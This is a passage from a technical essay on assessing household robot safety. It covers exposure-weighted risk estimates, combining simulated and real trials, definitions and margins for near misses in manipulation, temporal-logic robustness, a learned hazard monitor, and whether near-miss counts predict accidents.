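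The weights were so uneven that, by a standard formula, the 50 trials were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted ones. Even so, the 95% interval for the original policy was 6–17%, narrower than the 2–20% or so that 50 ordinary trials would give at the same failure rate. This is presumably because most failures occurred in scenes with small weights. A single failure in a scene that the model predicted to be safe could have changed the estimate considerably. The interval cannot reflect that possibility because it was calculated from the same 50 trials.

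### When the weights are wrong

Reweighting corrects for the tester's choice of scenes only if the exposure figures are right. Suppose a family drinks a lot of tea, so that the robot carries the kettle past the child in 10% of its tasks instead of 2%:

| | Assumed use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle trips a year | 100 | 500 |
| Crockery tasks a year | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Probability of failure per scenario | 0.98% | 0.91% |
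| Risk (points a year) | 149 | 545 |

The true risk is 3.7 times the estimate. The pfs has nevertheless fallen, because the robot handles the kettle more reliably than the plates. More tests would not reveal the error, because they improve the estimates of the failure probabilities but don't measure how often the family makes tea.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simpler example, an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by reweighting existing results. A robot developer can reweight a catalog of old test runs in the same way, provided it contains every type of scene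 that matters.

### Many simulated runs and few real ones

Estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Simulated runs are much cheaper, but they estimate how often the robot fails in the simulator rather than in real use.

Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether simulated and real rates agree. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points. The confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. A better simulator, with a rate of 2.9%, just passes. Another 50,000 runs in it give a rate of 2.83%, with an interval of 2.7–3.0%.

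This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a failure rate from about 1.8% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for further evidence, such as evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models. They also warn that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none, so a simulator that also underestimates them may pass the test.

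Researchers in manipulation have instead used real runs to correct the simulated average. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes one such method, SureSim. It recreates each real test in simulation and adds many tests that exist only there. In its simplest form,

estimate = average of the additional simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tests.

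If the robot scores 70% in the additional simulations, and 10 points lower in reality than in simulation on the paired tests, its estimated real-world score is 60%. The method works even if the simulator is biased, because subtracting the 10 points removes the bias on average.

The first experiment tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The robot tried to pick up other objects, with five real attempts per object and partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real objects than real tests alone would have needed for the same precision.

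For a second policy, π0, the saving was over 20%. It disappeared when the researchers left out the most difficult of four starting positions, which also lowered the correlation between real and simulated scores from 0.59 to about zero. The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both kinds of score vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

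Pairing is often impractical, since a tester has to measure the real scene and rebuild it. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) avoid pairing by using a model that predicts success from an image of the starting scene. For a block-stacking task, they trained the model on 5,000 simulated runs, adapted it with 100 real ones, and photographed 200 more real arrangements of blocks without running the robot. Their estimate is the average prediction for these photographs plus the average prediction error on real runs that the model had not seen. This reduced the variance of the estimate in every version they tried. The largest reported reduction, 38.4%, comes from a driving experiment.

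Other methods need fewer real trials because they stop comparing two policies once there is enough evidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer trials than when the number is fixed in advance. Such a comparison shows which policy is better, but not how often either one causes harm.

The savings in real trials may not carry over from task success to safety. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, the simulator predicted success rates well but violation rates hardly at all. In the task with crowded tableware, violations occurred only in the real runs. SureSim's formula would still give the correct violation rate there, because the simulated average is zero and the correction supplies the whole estimate, but it would save no real trials.

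### Missing exposure data

The main objection to this approach is that developers have no exposure data for household robots comparable to the traffic recordings Liu and colleagues use. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists the best-documented long studies in homes. One of them collected 13 hours of data in 22 homes and tested 109 tasks in 10 homes over about 30 days. Such a study covers the tasks researchers gave a robot, which may differ from the tasks a family would give it.

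Hour-long runs are the nearest equivalent to test miles. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a protocol in which a robot repeats a task for an hour while testers count how often a person has to intervene. This measures the robot's reliability at that task, but not how often anyone would need the task done. Without figures for how often tasks are needed, a developer has to guess the exposures, and the kettle example shows how misleading a precise-looking result based on guesses can be.

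One reply is that companies can learn the exposures from robots already in use. Their logs would have to record how often the robot attempts each kind of task, because counts of events are not estimates of risk without a defined exposure (*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026). The logs would also have to be detailed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a vehicle's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A robot's log that records "object dropped" without naming the object would presumably cause similar problems. Privacy is another obstacle. *Reliability is a user-specific property of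 large language models* (2026) lists it among the reasons usage records for language models are incomplete, and a household robot's records may include video of people's homes.

Logs also come too late for the first robots. Salako and Muhammad mention limiting the risk through staged deployment, in which early operation is small and expands as evidence of safety accumulates. A manufacturer might start in homes without small children, but the logs from those homes would provide no evidence about carrying a kettle past a child.

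Until better data exist, even a rough profile may improve the choice of tests. Wiesbrock reports that choosing tests with rough statistical models worked significantly better in experiments than choosing them by combinations of properties. For a safety claim, a developer can calculate the risk under several profiles and report the highest. The invented robot has a risk of 50 points a year in a home where it never carries the kettle past a child, 149 in the assumed home and 545 in the tea-drinking home. Because the risk is a weighted sum, any mixture of these three profiles falls between 50 and 545, so the developer only has to check the extremes. The bound doesn't cover a home outside this range, and a very wide range may give a bound too high to be useful.

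A more radical reply is to do without exposures. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle, and argues that highly automated vehicles compare approximately the same way on this measure as on crash rates. The method can help a developer choose between two systems, but it does not give a probability of harm because it does not weight each scenario by its probability, as the crash rate does.

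Even a correct profile can become outdated. Zhao and colleagues name changing profiles as an open problem for vehicles, for example when roadworks begin. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring the profile, updating the upper bound on risk whenever the profile changes, and running more tests if the bound has become too high. A home robot's success could change its profile, because a family that has come to trust it with the plates may start asking it to carry the kettle.

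## What counts as a near miss when contact is part of the task

To estimate how often a robot causes near misses, an assessor first has to define a near miss. On the road, any contact between two vehicles is an accident, so closeness to contact is a reasonable proxy for closeness to harm. This proxy doesn't work for manipulation robots, because they have to touch things to do their work.

Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a cup and approaching it at 0.2 m/s. Time to collision (TTC) is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5 seconds, which is below every threshold that Westhofen lists for traffic. TTC then falls to zero, as it does in every successful grasp. If a bystander's hand were there instead of the cup, TTC would be the same, but the situation would be an emergency.

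A tester could exclude the cup from the calculation to stop the false alarm, but the metric would then not measure anything the robot does to the cup, including crushing it. Once the robot has picked up the cup, the tester also has to treat it as part of the robot, because a cup of hot tea can hit someone.

### Hayward's definition and ISO 45001

TTC began as a way to measure the looser idea of a near miss. In a passage that Antonsson quotes, Hayward describes a near miss as a traffic event with "more than an ordinary amount of danger" for the people involved.

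ISO 45001, the international standard for managing workplace safety, defines an incident as a work-related event that "could or does result in injury and ill health", without mentioning distance or time. People may call an incident a near miss if no injury or ill health follows. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Incident* reproduces this definition with a note that an incident can occur without any nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement.

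The ISO definition covers both a slipping kettle and a swinging arm. However, it has no scale for ranking near misses, and "could" excludes very little, since a robot carrying a knife through an occupied room could injure someone at any moment. The definition also leaves out events that threaten only property, such as a vase nearly falling. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, includes possible damage in its description of near misses.

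Hayward's phrase could narrow the ISO definition. If a robot normally carries a mug with 12 degrees of tilt to spare, a run with only one degree to spare has more than the ordinary danger. But a clumsy robot's ordinary margin is small, so a tester would have to take the baseline from careful operation, such as human demonstrations.

Another way to identify near misses is to look for evasive action. The 100-Car study, a large study of everyday driving that Antonsson also quotes, defined a near-crash as any circumstance that requires a rapid evasive maneuver, such as braking at more than 0.5 g. A robot that fails to notice a hand will not swerve to avoid it. The person may snatch the hand away, which a camera could detect, but if the robot fails to notice a wineglass, there will be no evasive action to detect.

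### Intended and unintended contact

Before software can measure how close a robot came to an unwanted contact, it has to tell unwanted contacts from wanted ones. In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) give unusually detailed rules for this. Their system predicts what the next second or so of a robot's movement would look like, and a small model called Safe-Guard replaces movements that seem dangerous with a retreat. To train and test it, they had to label thousands of short stretches of movement as hazardous or safe.

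For each task, someone declares the target objects, the surfaces that may support them, and any other contacts the task requires, such as pressing the button on an alarm clock. Apart from those required contacts, the main rules are:

| Contact | Condition | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Both finger pads touch a target object as the gripper closes | Intended |
| Placement | A held target touches a declared support with an impulse below 0.05 N·s per simulation step | Intended |
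| Any other contact of the robot or a held object | The impulse exceeds 0.005 N·s per step | Hazard |

Impulse is force multiplied by time. A step in the main simulator lasts 4 milliseconds, so the limits correspond to average forces of 12.5 N and 1.25 N. The robot may set a cup down on the table with a force of 10 N, but the same force against the neighboring cup is a hazard. The rules put no upper limit on grasp force, so crushing an egg would count as an intended contact.

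With one exception, these labels don't record near misses. A gripper that passes 2 mm from a wineglass gets the same label as one that stays half a metre away. The exception is the rule for sharp objects near animals, which labels a movement hazardous if the object comes within 5 cm of a model of an animal, even without contact. The rule for a person's hand requires contact, so a knife that stops 1 cm from a hand counts as safe.

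### Five kinds of margin

Researchers have measured closeness to harm in manipulation in several ways, which fall roughly into five groups:

| Margin | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Distance to something the robot must not touch − smallest acceptable distance | Arm 1.67 cm from a block, with a required 1.5 cm: 0.17 cm left |
| Force | 1 − load ÷ limit | Load of 14 on a wineglass that can take 15: 7% left |
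| Stability | Tilt, slip or distance from an edge, compared with its limit | Mug tilted by 15°, spills at 20°: 5° left |
| Time to recover | Time until harm − time needed to prevent it | Pan overheats in 3 minutes, robot needs 1 minute to reach it: 2 minutes left |
| Order of actions | How far one condition was met before the next action began | Table carries 2.6 N of a cup's weight at release, with a required 2 N: 0.6 N left |

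The separation example comes from a simulated experiment in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024). The experiment added a controller that steers a policy's movements around new obstacles. A red block was an obstacle, but the robot was free to touch the yellow block that marked its target. The controller checks for collisions using simplified shapes, so a remaining margin of 1.7 mm may be smaller than the error in those shapes.

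A separation margin also requires measuring where things are. Shan and colleagues asked ten general-purpose AI models whether a knife movement would injure a person whose hand might be on the cutting board. Five of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reacted to the knife instead of the position of the hand and predicted danger in all 21 cases, although 14 were safe.

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends limiting the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse, with different limits for different regions and phases of a task. For example, a robot could be allowed to press harder on a jar lid when unscrewing it than when moving it.

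Stability can depend on friction. If two fingers each press on a mug with a force N, and the friction coefficient is μ, they can hold a weight of up to 2μN. With μ = 0.4 and N = 10 newtons, that is 8 N, so a mug that weighs 4.9 N leaves a margin of 3.1 N. If the grip weakens to 6.5 N per finger, the margin falls to 0.3 N, although the mug hasn't moved and a camera would show nothing unusual.

A wide separation margin doesn't make up for poor stability. In 400 simulated trials without a monitor, Shan and colleagues found 52 in which the first hazard was an unwanted contact and 56 in which it was a loss of support, such as a slip or a fall. They then added a program that had access to the exact shape of every object and rejected movements that came within 8 mm of an unwanted contact. The contacts fell to 11 trials, but the losses of support fell only to 49. Safe-Guard, which was trained on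 examples of both hazards, reduced the contacts to 14 and the losses of support to 25.

### Loads below the damage threshold

A pass-or-fail limit hides near misses even if it measures the right force. *RATE* (2026), for instance, reports what share of trials succeeded while also meeting a contact-safety criterion, which doesn't show how narrowly they met it. The damage model in OopsieVerse has the same problem, because an object loses no health until the load passes its threshold. Dividing the load by the threshold would solve it:

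| Contact | Load | Threshold | Health lost | Load ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass, light touch | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wineglass, hard knock | 14 | 15 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Plate, hard knock | 45 | 50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Coffee cup, hard knock | 55 | 150 | 0 | 0.37 |

The damage model rates all four contacts as equally harmless. The ratio identifies two of them as near misses, and a search program could try to raise it from one run to the next. But the ratio does not compare the danger to different objects very well. The wineglass is destroyed at a load of 16, two units above the hard knock in the table. The plate, at almost the same ratio, would need another 15 units to lose all its health. The tester could report both the ratio and the damage that a slightly harder knock would have done.

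### The distance from breaking a rule

Rules in temporal logic are usually true or false, but some versions also yield a number. In signal temporal logic, each basic statement compares a measured quantity with a limit, such as "the mug is at least 0.5 m from the child". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define its robustness as the amount by which the quantity clears the limit. It is positive if the statement holds and negative if it doesn't. Longer rules combine these amounts:

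- p and q: the smaller of the two values
- p or q: the larger of the two values
- always p: the smallest value over time
- eventually p: the largest value over time

Suppose a robot must always keep a mug at least 0.5 m from a child and never tilt it by more than 20 degrees. Metres and degrees are not comparable, so the tester divides each margin by its limit:

| Step | Distance | (Distance − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 | Tilt | (20 − tilt) ÷ 20 | Smaller value |
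|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 m | 1.40 | 4° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.9 m | 0.80 | 6° | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | 0.20 | 5° | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | 0.40 | 17° | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.0 m | 1.00 | 8° | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The robustness of the run is 0.15. The robot kept the rule and came closest to breaking it at step 3, because of the tilt. Without the division, the result would depend on the units. The smallest margins are 0.1 m and 3 degrees, so distance would determine the robustness if it were measured in metres (0.1 against 3), but tilt would determine it if distance were measured in centimetres (10 against 3).

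Rules about order can have a robustness too. Suppose the robot must grip a cup with at least 5 N until the table carries at least 2 N of its weight:

| Step | Grip force | Grip force − 5 | Weight on table | Weight − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 N | 7 | 0 N | −2 |
| 1 | 11 N | 6 | 0.5 N | −1.5 |
| 2 | 9 N | 4 | 2.6 N | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 N | −4 | 3.0 N | 1 |

For each step, the software takes the smaller of the weight margin at that step and the lowest grip margin up to that point. This gives −2, −1.5, 0.6 and −4 N. The robustness is the largest value, 0.6 N. If the robot had opened the gripper one step earlier, the robustness would have been −1.5 N, a violation. Tumova and colleagues also mention temporal robustness, which measures how well a run tolerates delays and early actions.

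*NL2SpaTiaL* (2025), which turns written instructions for manipulation into rules of this kind, uses the same signed margin. The margin sometimes has a direct physical meaning. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) applies it to the rule that a walking robot's center of mass must stay within a safe region. The robustness then equals the robot's safety margin against losing its balance, and the planning software chooses movements that maximize it.

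Many of SafeManip's rules would first need new predicates. Whether an object is inside a cabinet can be replaced by its depth in centimetres, but whether the gripper has touched raw chicken has no obvious intermediate value. Even when robustness is measured well, it shows only how close the robot came to breaking a rule. A robot can nearly hurt someone without breaking any requirement, as the note in ISO 45001 allows, for example if nobody wrote a rule about the mug's handle catching on a sleeve.

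### Hot tea past a child

The choice of margin can decide which run a tester examines. Suppose a robot carries hot tea past a child three times. The tea spills at a tilt of 20 degrees, the child could run toward the mug at 1.6 m/s (the speed that Thumm and colleagues assume for people), and the robot can slow the mug by 0.5 m/s every second:

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the child | **0.4 m** | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
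| Speed of the mug | 0.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Largest tilt | 3° | 15° | 8° |
| Tilt left before a spill | 17° | **5°** | 12° |
| Time for the child to reach the mug | 0.25 s | 0.75 s | 0.5 s |
| Time needed to stop the mug | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Time left to recover | −0.15 s | 0.15 s | **−1.1 s** |

Run A is the worst by distance, run B by tilt and run C by time. Distance matters most if the child reaches out, tilt if the robot jerks, and time if the child starts running. Huck and colleagues' risk metric would score run A as zero because the robot moves more slowly than 250 mm/s.

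A single rule can combine the margins, but the result depends on whether the rule joins them with "and" or "or". If the rule requires both a safe distance and a level mug, run A is the worst, with a robustness of −0.2. If it requires at least one of the two, because a scald needs both a spill and a child nearby, run A scores 0.85 and run C is the worst, with 0.6. (This assumes that the tilt is greatest at the closest point.) The "or" rule is closer to how a scald happens, but it accepts a run in which only one safeguard is left. A tester filling a catalog might keep the worst run by each margin, just as Westhofen and colleagues recommend several metrics for driving.

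### Harm that comes later

A robot that handles raw chicken and then a salad bowl may make someone ill two days later, even though nothing dangerous seems to come close to anyone at the time. No minimum in distance or TTC would mark the event. The same is true if the robot leaves a burner on under an empty pan.

Whether these are near misses depends on the definition. According to OSHwiki, most researchers count only events that occurred, while some also count unsafe acts and unsafe conditions. The broader definition suits robot tests better because a simulated run ends long before anyone would fall ill. A burner left on then counts as a near miss as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, and the time left to recover shows how serious it is. Contamination has no such time limit, so a tester could instead count the safeguards that remain. For example, a dirty knife is less serious in the dishwasher,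 where it will still be washed, than next to the bread.

The tester also has to find the action that caused a delayed harm. Shan and colleagues replay the simulation from a saved state while the robot holds still. If the harm still occurs, an earlier movement caused it. Of the 400 trials with Safe-Guard, 39 still contained a hazard, and in 12 of these an earlier movement caused it. Most of the 12 were losses of support, such as an object tipping over after the robot has put it down. Safe-Guard looks only about one second ahead, so it can miss harms delayed by only a few seconds, and the harm from a burner left on for ten minutes would be far outside its range.

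### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is normally the safe response for factory robots, so the time they need to recover is the time they need to stop. This measure doesn't work for a robot carrying hot tea, because a hard stop can spill it. When a mug slows down, the surface of the liquid tilts relative to the mug by arctan(deceleration ÷ 9.8 m/s²). An emergency stop at 4 m/s² tilts it by 22 degrees, enough to spill the tea in the example even if the mug is upright. In run C, such a stop would take 0.2 seconds, but the tea would spill 80 cm from the child. The gentle stop at 0.5 m/s² tilts the liquid by 3 degrees but takes 1.6 seconds, during which the mug travels another 64 cm.

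A stationary robot can still be dangerous. If a heavy pot is slipping out of its gripper, the pot can fall even though the arm has stopped. The tester should therefore measure how long the robot takes to remove the hazard, for example by setting the pot on the counter, rather than how long the arm takes to stop.

When Shan and colleagues' simulated robot rejects a movement, it keeps its grip and moves back toward an earlier position. After three rejections in a row, it stops. In 2 of the 39 trials with a remaining hazard, the hazard began during a retreat or a stop. In a separate set of 160 trials, no retreat caused a hazard. These numbers are low, but the tasks involved blocks and empty mugs, which are easy to hold safely while the robot waits.

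### Counting events

A monitor that checks a simulation hundreds of times a second can count one near miss hundreds of times. In one part of Joy's experiment, a fault sent the robot arm toward targets it could not reach. The monitor recorded 124 violations, which came from two incidents that together lasted 602 simulation steps, or 2.5 seconds.

Joy's software opens an incident at the first violation and closes it after 15 steps (about 0.06 seconds) without another. Varying this window from 1 to 60 steps did not change the number of incidents, which Joy attributes to violations that continued without a break. But there were 124 records over 602 steps, about one for every five steps, so the monitor presumably did not record every step. If it had found four steps without a violation between each record and the next, a one-step window would have produced many more incidents.

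The window would matter in other situations. If a mug taps a glass three times at intervals of 0.1 seconds (24 steps), a 15-step window gives three incidents and a 30-step window gives one. A tester who wants to know how many mistakes the policy made should probably count one, while a tester worried about the glass should count three.

The number of near misses also depends on whether software counts movements or trials. In the 400 trials with Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues found that the policy proposed 178 hazardous movements, but these came from only 105 trials. After a retreat, the policy often proposed a similar movement again.

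The force threshold also changes the count. Joy's monitor records a collision only above 3,000 N, about the weight of 300 kg, because ordinary grasps in that simulator produced 2,000–2,600 N. Such a high threshold reflects the simulator more than what would hurt a person, and few contacts would ever count. Similarly, OSHwiki notes that workplace near-miss reports typically increase after an awareness campaign, even though the risks have not. Two robots' near-miss counts are therefore comparable only if their monitors use the same thresholds and the same rules for grouping events.

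### Staged tests with a bottle and a cup

Shan and colleagues also tested Safe-Guard on a real robot arm. They staged three hazards in 20 layouts each: a bottle in the robot's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and an approach lowered by 3 cm so that the fingers pressed against the table. A run counted as hazardous if the bottle toppled, the cup fell off the table, or the gripper pressed on the table with more than 15 N. Two observers judged the runs without knowing which monitor was active. For comparison, the researchers used a pure separation margin, checking with a depth camera whether the gripper's planned path came within 1.5 cm of an object.

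| | No monitor | Depth check | Safe-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, bottle in the path | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Hazards, cup near the edge | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Hazards, lowered approach | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| All hazards | 43 of 60 | 19 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| False alarms in layouts without the hazard | – | 9 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

Safe-Guard avoided more hazards than the depth check and raised fewer false alarms. With Safe-Guard, the robot completed its task in 44 of the 60 hazardous layouts, compared with 18 without a monitor, so the improvement did not come from simply stopping the robot.

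Three false alarms in 60 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1–14% per run. In the simulated trials, where hazards arose by themselves, 78% of the movements that Safe-Guard rejected were harmless, because only about 2% of all proposed movements were hazardous. Each unnecessary rejection makes the robot retreat briefly, for an average of 1.4 seconds in another set of trials, which is a reasonable delay during operation. But if a tester counted rejections as near misses, most of the movements counted would be harmless.

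The layouts without hazards contained no obstacle, so they also leave open the most difficult question, which is how often Safe-Guard would reject a movement that passes close to a bottle without touching it. The results don't distinguish a bottle that wobbled from one that stood still, either. The recordings already contain much of the information needed to make such distinctions. For example, the log from the force sensor in the robot's wrist would show whether any of the supposedly safe approaches pressed on the table with 14 N.

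## Whether criticality scores predict harm

A tester who learns that a gripper pressed on the table with 14 N, just under the limit, knows something useful only if such presses have something to do with harm. Every criticality score depends on an assumption of this kind. *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025), which proposes a score for testing automated vehicles, interprets the hazard of a scenario as its closeness to a collision. The assumption combines three claims, and any of them can be true without the others:

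- **Ranking:** situations with worse scores are more dangerous.
- **Counting:** places, drivers or systems with more near misses also have more accidents.
- **Realism:** critical cases in a simulator resemble those that occur in reality.

A program that searches for critical scenarios depends mainly on how the scores rank them. A developer who estimates accident rates from near misses needs near-miss counts to correspond to accident counts, and one who fills a scenario catalog from simulation also needs the simulated scenarios to be realistic.

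### Rankings and human judgement

Time to collision (TTC) can't rank crashes by severity. Antonsson quotes an earlier researcher who observed that the lowest TTC is zero whether a driver barely nudges another car or hits it at 70 mph. He also quotes a researcher who found that severe conflicts have a low TTC, but that observers don't regard all low-TTC conflicts as severe.

The German research project VVM, which develops ways to verify automated vehicles for cities, worked on a more systematic check. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, define the validity of a metric as how closely it represents the actual probability and severity of an accident. In practice, they propose comparing it with human judgement. An expert labels a set of scenarios as critical or uncritical, and the tester calculates sensitivity and specificity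 for every possible threshold. The best threshold is the one with the highest value of

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

In their example, which uses TTC on variations of a single scenario, the best threshold was 0.24 seconds, with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 94% (J = 0.65). TTC thresholds are usually between one and three seconds, so a threshold borrowed from another study could be far off. J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although a catalog mainly needs high sensitivity.

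This procedure tests whether the metric agrees with the people who provided the labels. If an expert considers distance but neglects speed, a metric that includes distance but not speed will match the expert's labels, and both will be wrong. Neurohr and colleagues suggest asking a larger sample of people, which would average out individual quirks but not a mistake that most people make.

### Near-crashes and crashes in the same cars

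The 100-Car study avoided relying on opinion by recording the same drivers with continuous video and motion sensors until some of them crashed. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared 68 of its crashes with 760 near-crashes. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 1.23 times the crash frequency, so five more would correspond to nearly three times the frequency.

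Crashes and near-crashes also had similar numbers of contributing factors, averaging 2.0 per crash and 2.1 per near-crash. The clearest difference was that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes and in 5 of 14 crashes.

This difference arises partly because an event counted as a near-crash only if it required a rapid evasive maneuver. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers can still use near-crashes to study risk factors. The difference is a bigger problem for choosing tests, because a catalog built from near-crashes would contain few cases in which nobody reacted, even though such cases made up a third of the crashes.

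The ratio of crashes to near-crashes also varied significantly with traffic density, road surface and road alignment, though not with weather or lighting. When Guo and colleagues pooled both kinds of event, their estimates became more precise but always understated how much a factor increased the risk of a crash. They consider this bias acceptable for identifying major risk factors when crashes are scarce.

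Jonasson and Rootzén were more critical. They found a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead and near-crashes in which the driver almost did. They concluded that in this study the crashes of this type, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. One possible reason is that the study counted as a crash any contact that measurably transferred kinetic energy, so a crash could be very mild.

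Knipling and af Wählberg (2019) object more generally that crashes differ by type and severity, so a mixture of hard braking, swerves and lane drifts cannot stand in for serious crashes. Knipling makes the same argument about research on truck drivers' working hours in *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015). *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* is more favorable to near-crashes as surrogates, but only those of high and moderate severity. For robots, this dispute is a reason to compare near-drops with drops and near-burns with burns, rather than combining them into one count.

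### How many near misses make an accident

Much larger datasets show that near-miss counts can rise with accident counts and still be difficult to convert into them. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared a surrogate, hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, adjusting for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

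Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate corresponds to 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both coefficients are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a weak relationship can be. The braking data were recent, while the crashes went back years, so the comparison can only reflect features of a road that change slowly.

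An assessor who applied the Virginian figure in California would badly overestimate the effect of hard braking. A robot developer could make the same mistake by measuring how many near-drops correspond to a broken glass in one kitchen and applying that ratio in another. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) cites the instability of such ratios as a reason to try extreme value theory instead.

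### Extrapolating from the worst near misses

Extreme value theory estimates how often events more extreme than any yet recorded will happen. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with the example of a sea wall. Engineers may have only ten years of measurements but need a wall that will last a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest recorded water levels and extend it. For traffic, the same method fits a curve to the worst near misses and extends it to estimate how often collisions will happen.

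A common version uses only the events beyond some threshold. For a high enough threshold, the amount y by which events exceed it approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

probability that the excess is at least y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how quickly large excesses become rare, and the shape ξ describes the end of the tail. If ξ is negative, the largest possible excess is σ/|ξ|.

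Suppose cameras at an intersection record 200 conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds in 1,000 hours, and no crash. A crash has a TTC of zero, so its excess is 1.5 seconds. If the fit gives σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2, the chance that a conflict is a crash is

(1 − 0.2 × 1.5 ÷ 0.4)⁵ = 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001.

With 200 conflicts, this gives about 0.2 crashes in 1,000 hours, or 1.7 a year. The result is very sensitive to the shape:

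| ξ (with σ = 0.4) | Chance that a conflict is a crash | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.9% | 16 |
| −0.2 | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.0015% | 0.03 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the fitted tail ends at a TTC of 0.17 seconds, so the model assigns zero probability to a crash. Real fits vary at least this much. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports values of ξ from −0.42 to −0.04 across five simulations of the same hour at an intersection. The scale also varied, which may partly offset the differences in ξ.

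The estimated crash rate also depends on the choice of score. Åsljung compared a measure of closeness to a collision with a measure of closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable, and the second gave much more credible crash rates. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung and colleagues applied the second measure to 250,000 km of human driving and found the estimated rate of rear-end collisions reasonable compared with crash statistics. However, fitting the curve to only the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly better than average. Åsljung attributes this to their being trained test drivers, which is plausible, but the result still depended on the cutoff for including events in the fit.

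Liu, Prato and Markkula tested whether simulated conflicts can predict crashes at five real intersections in Leeds. Police had recorded 17 crashes there in three years, with rates at individual intersections ranging from 0.33 to 2.67 a year. With a traffic simulator trained on recorded driving, the average prediction fell within the 95% interval for the real crash rate at all five intersections when the researchers fitted each of the five simulated hours separately. When they pooled the hours before fitting, the prediction fell within the interval at only three.

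These intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every intersection would also have fallen inside all five. A guess of one a year would have had a smaller average error (0.53) than either set of predictions (0.61 and 0.56). But these guesses require knowing the typical crash rate, whereas the simulation used no crash data and still identified the most dangerous intersection. Even so, 17 crashes are too few to show much more than that the predictions have the right order of magnitude.

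Without crash data, researchers can test only part of the extrapolation. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's automated vehicles to compare the predicted number of very close near misses with the observed number. The predictions were mostly too high, and some observed counts fell outside the confidence intervals. The comparison could not test the last step of the extrapolation, from very close misses to crashes.

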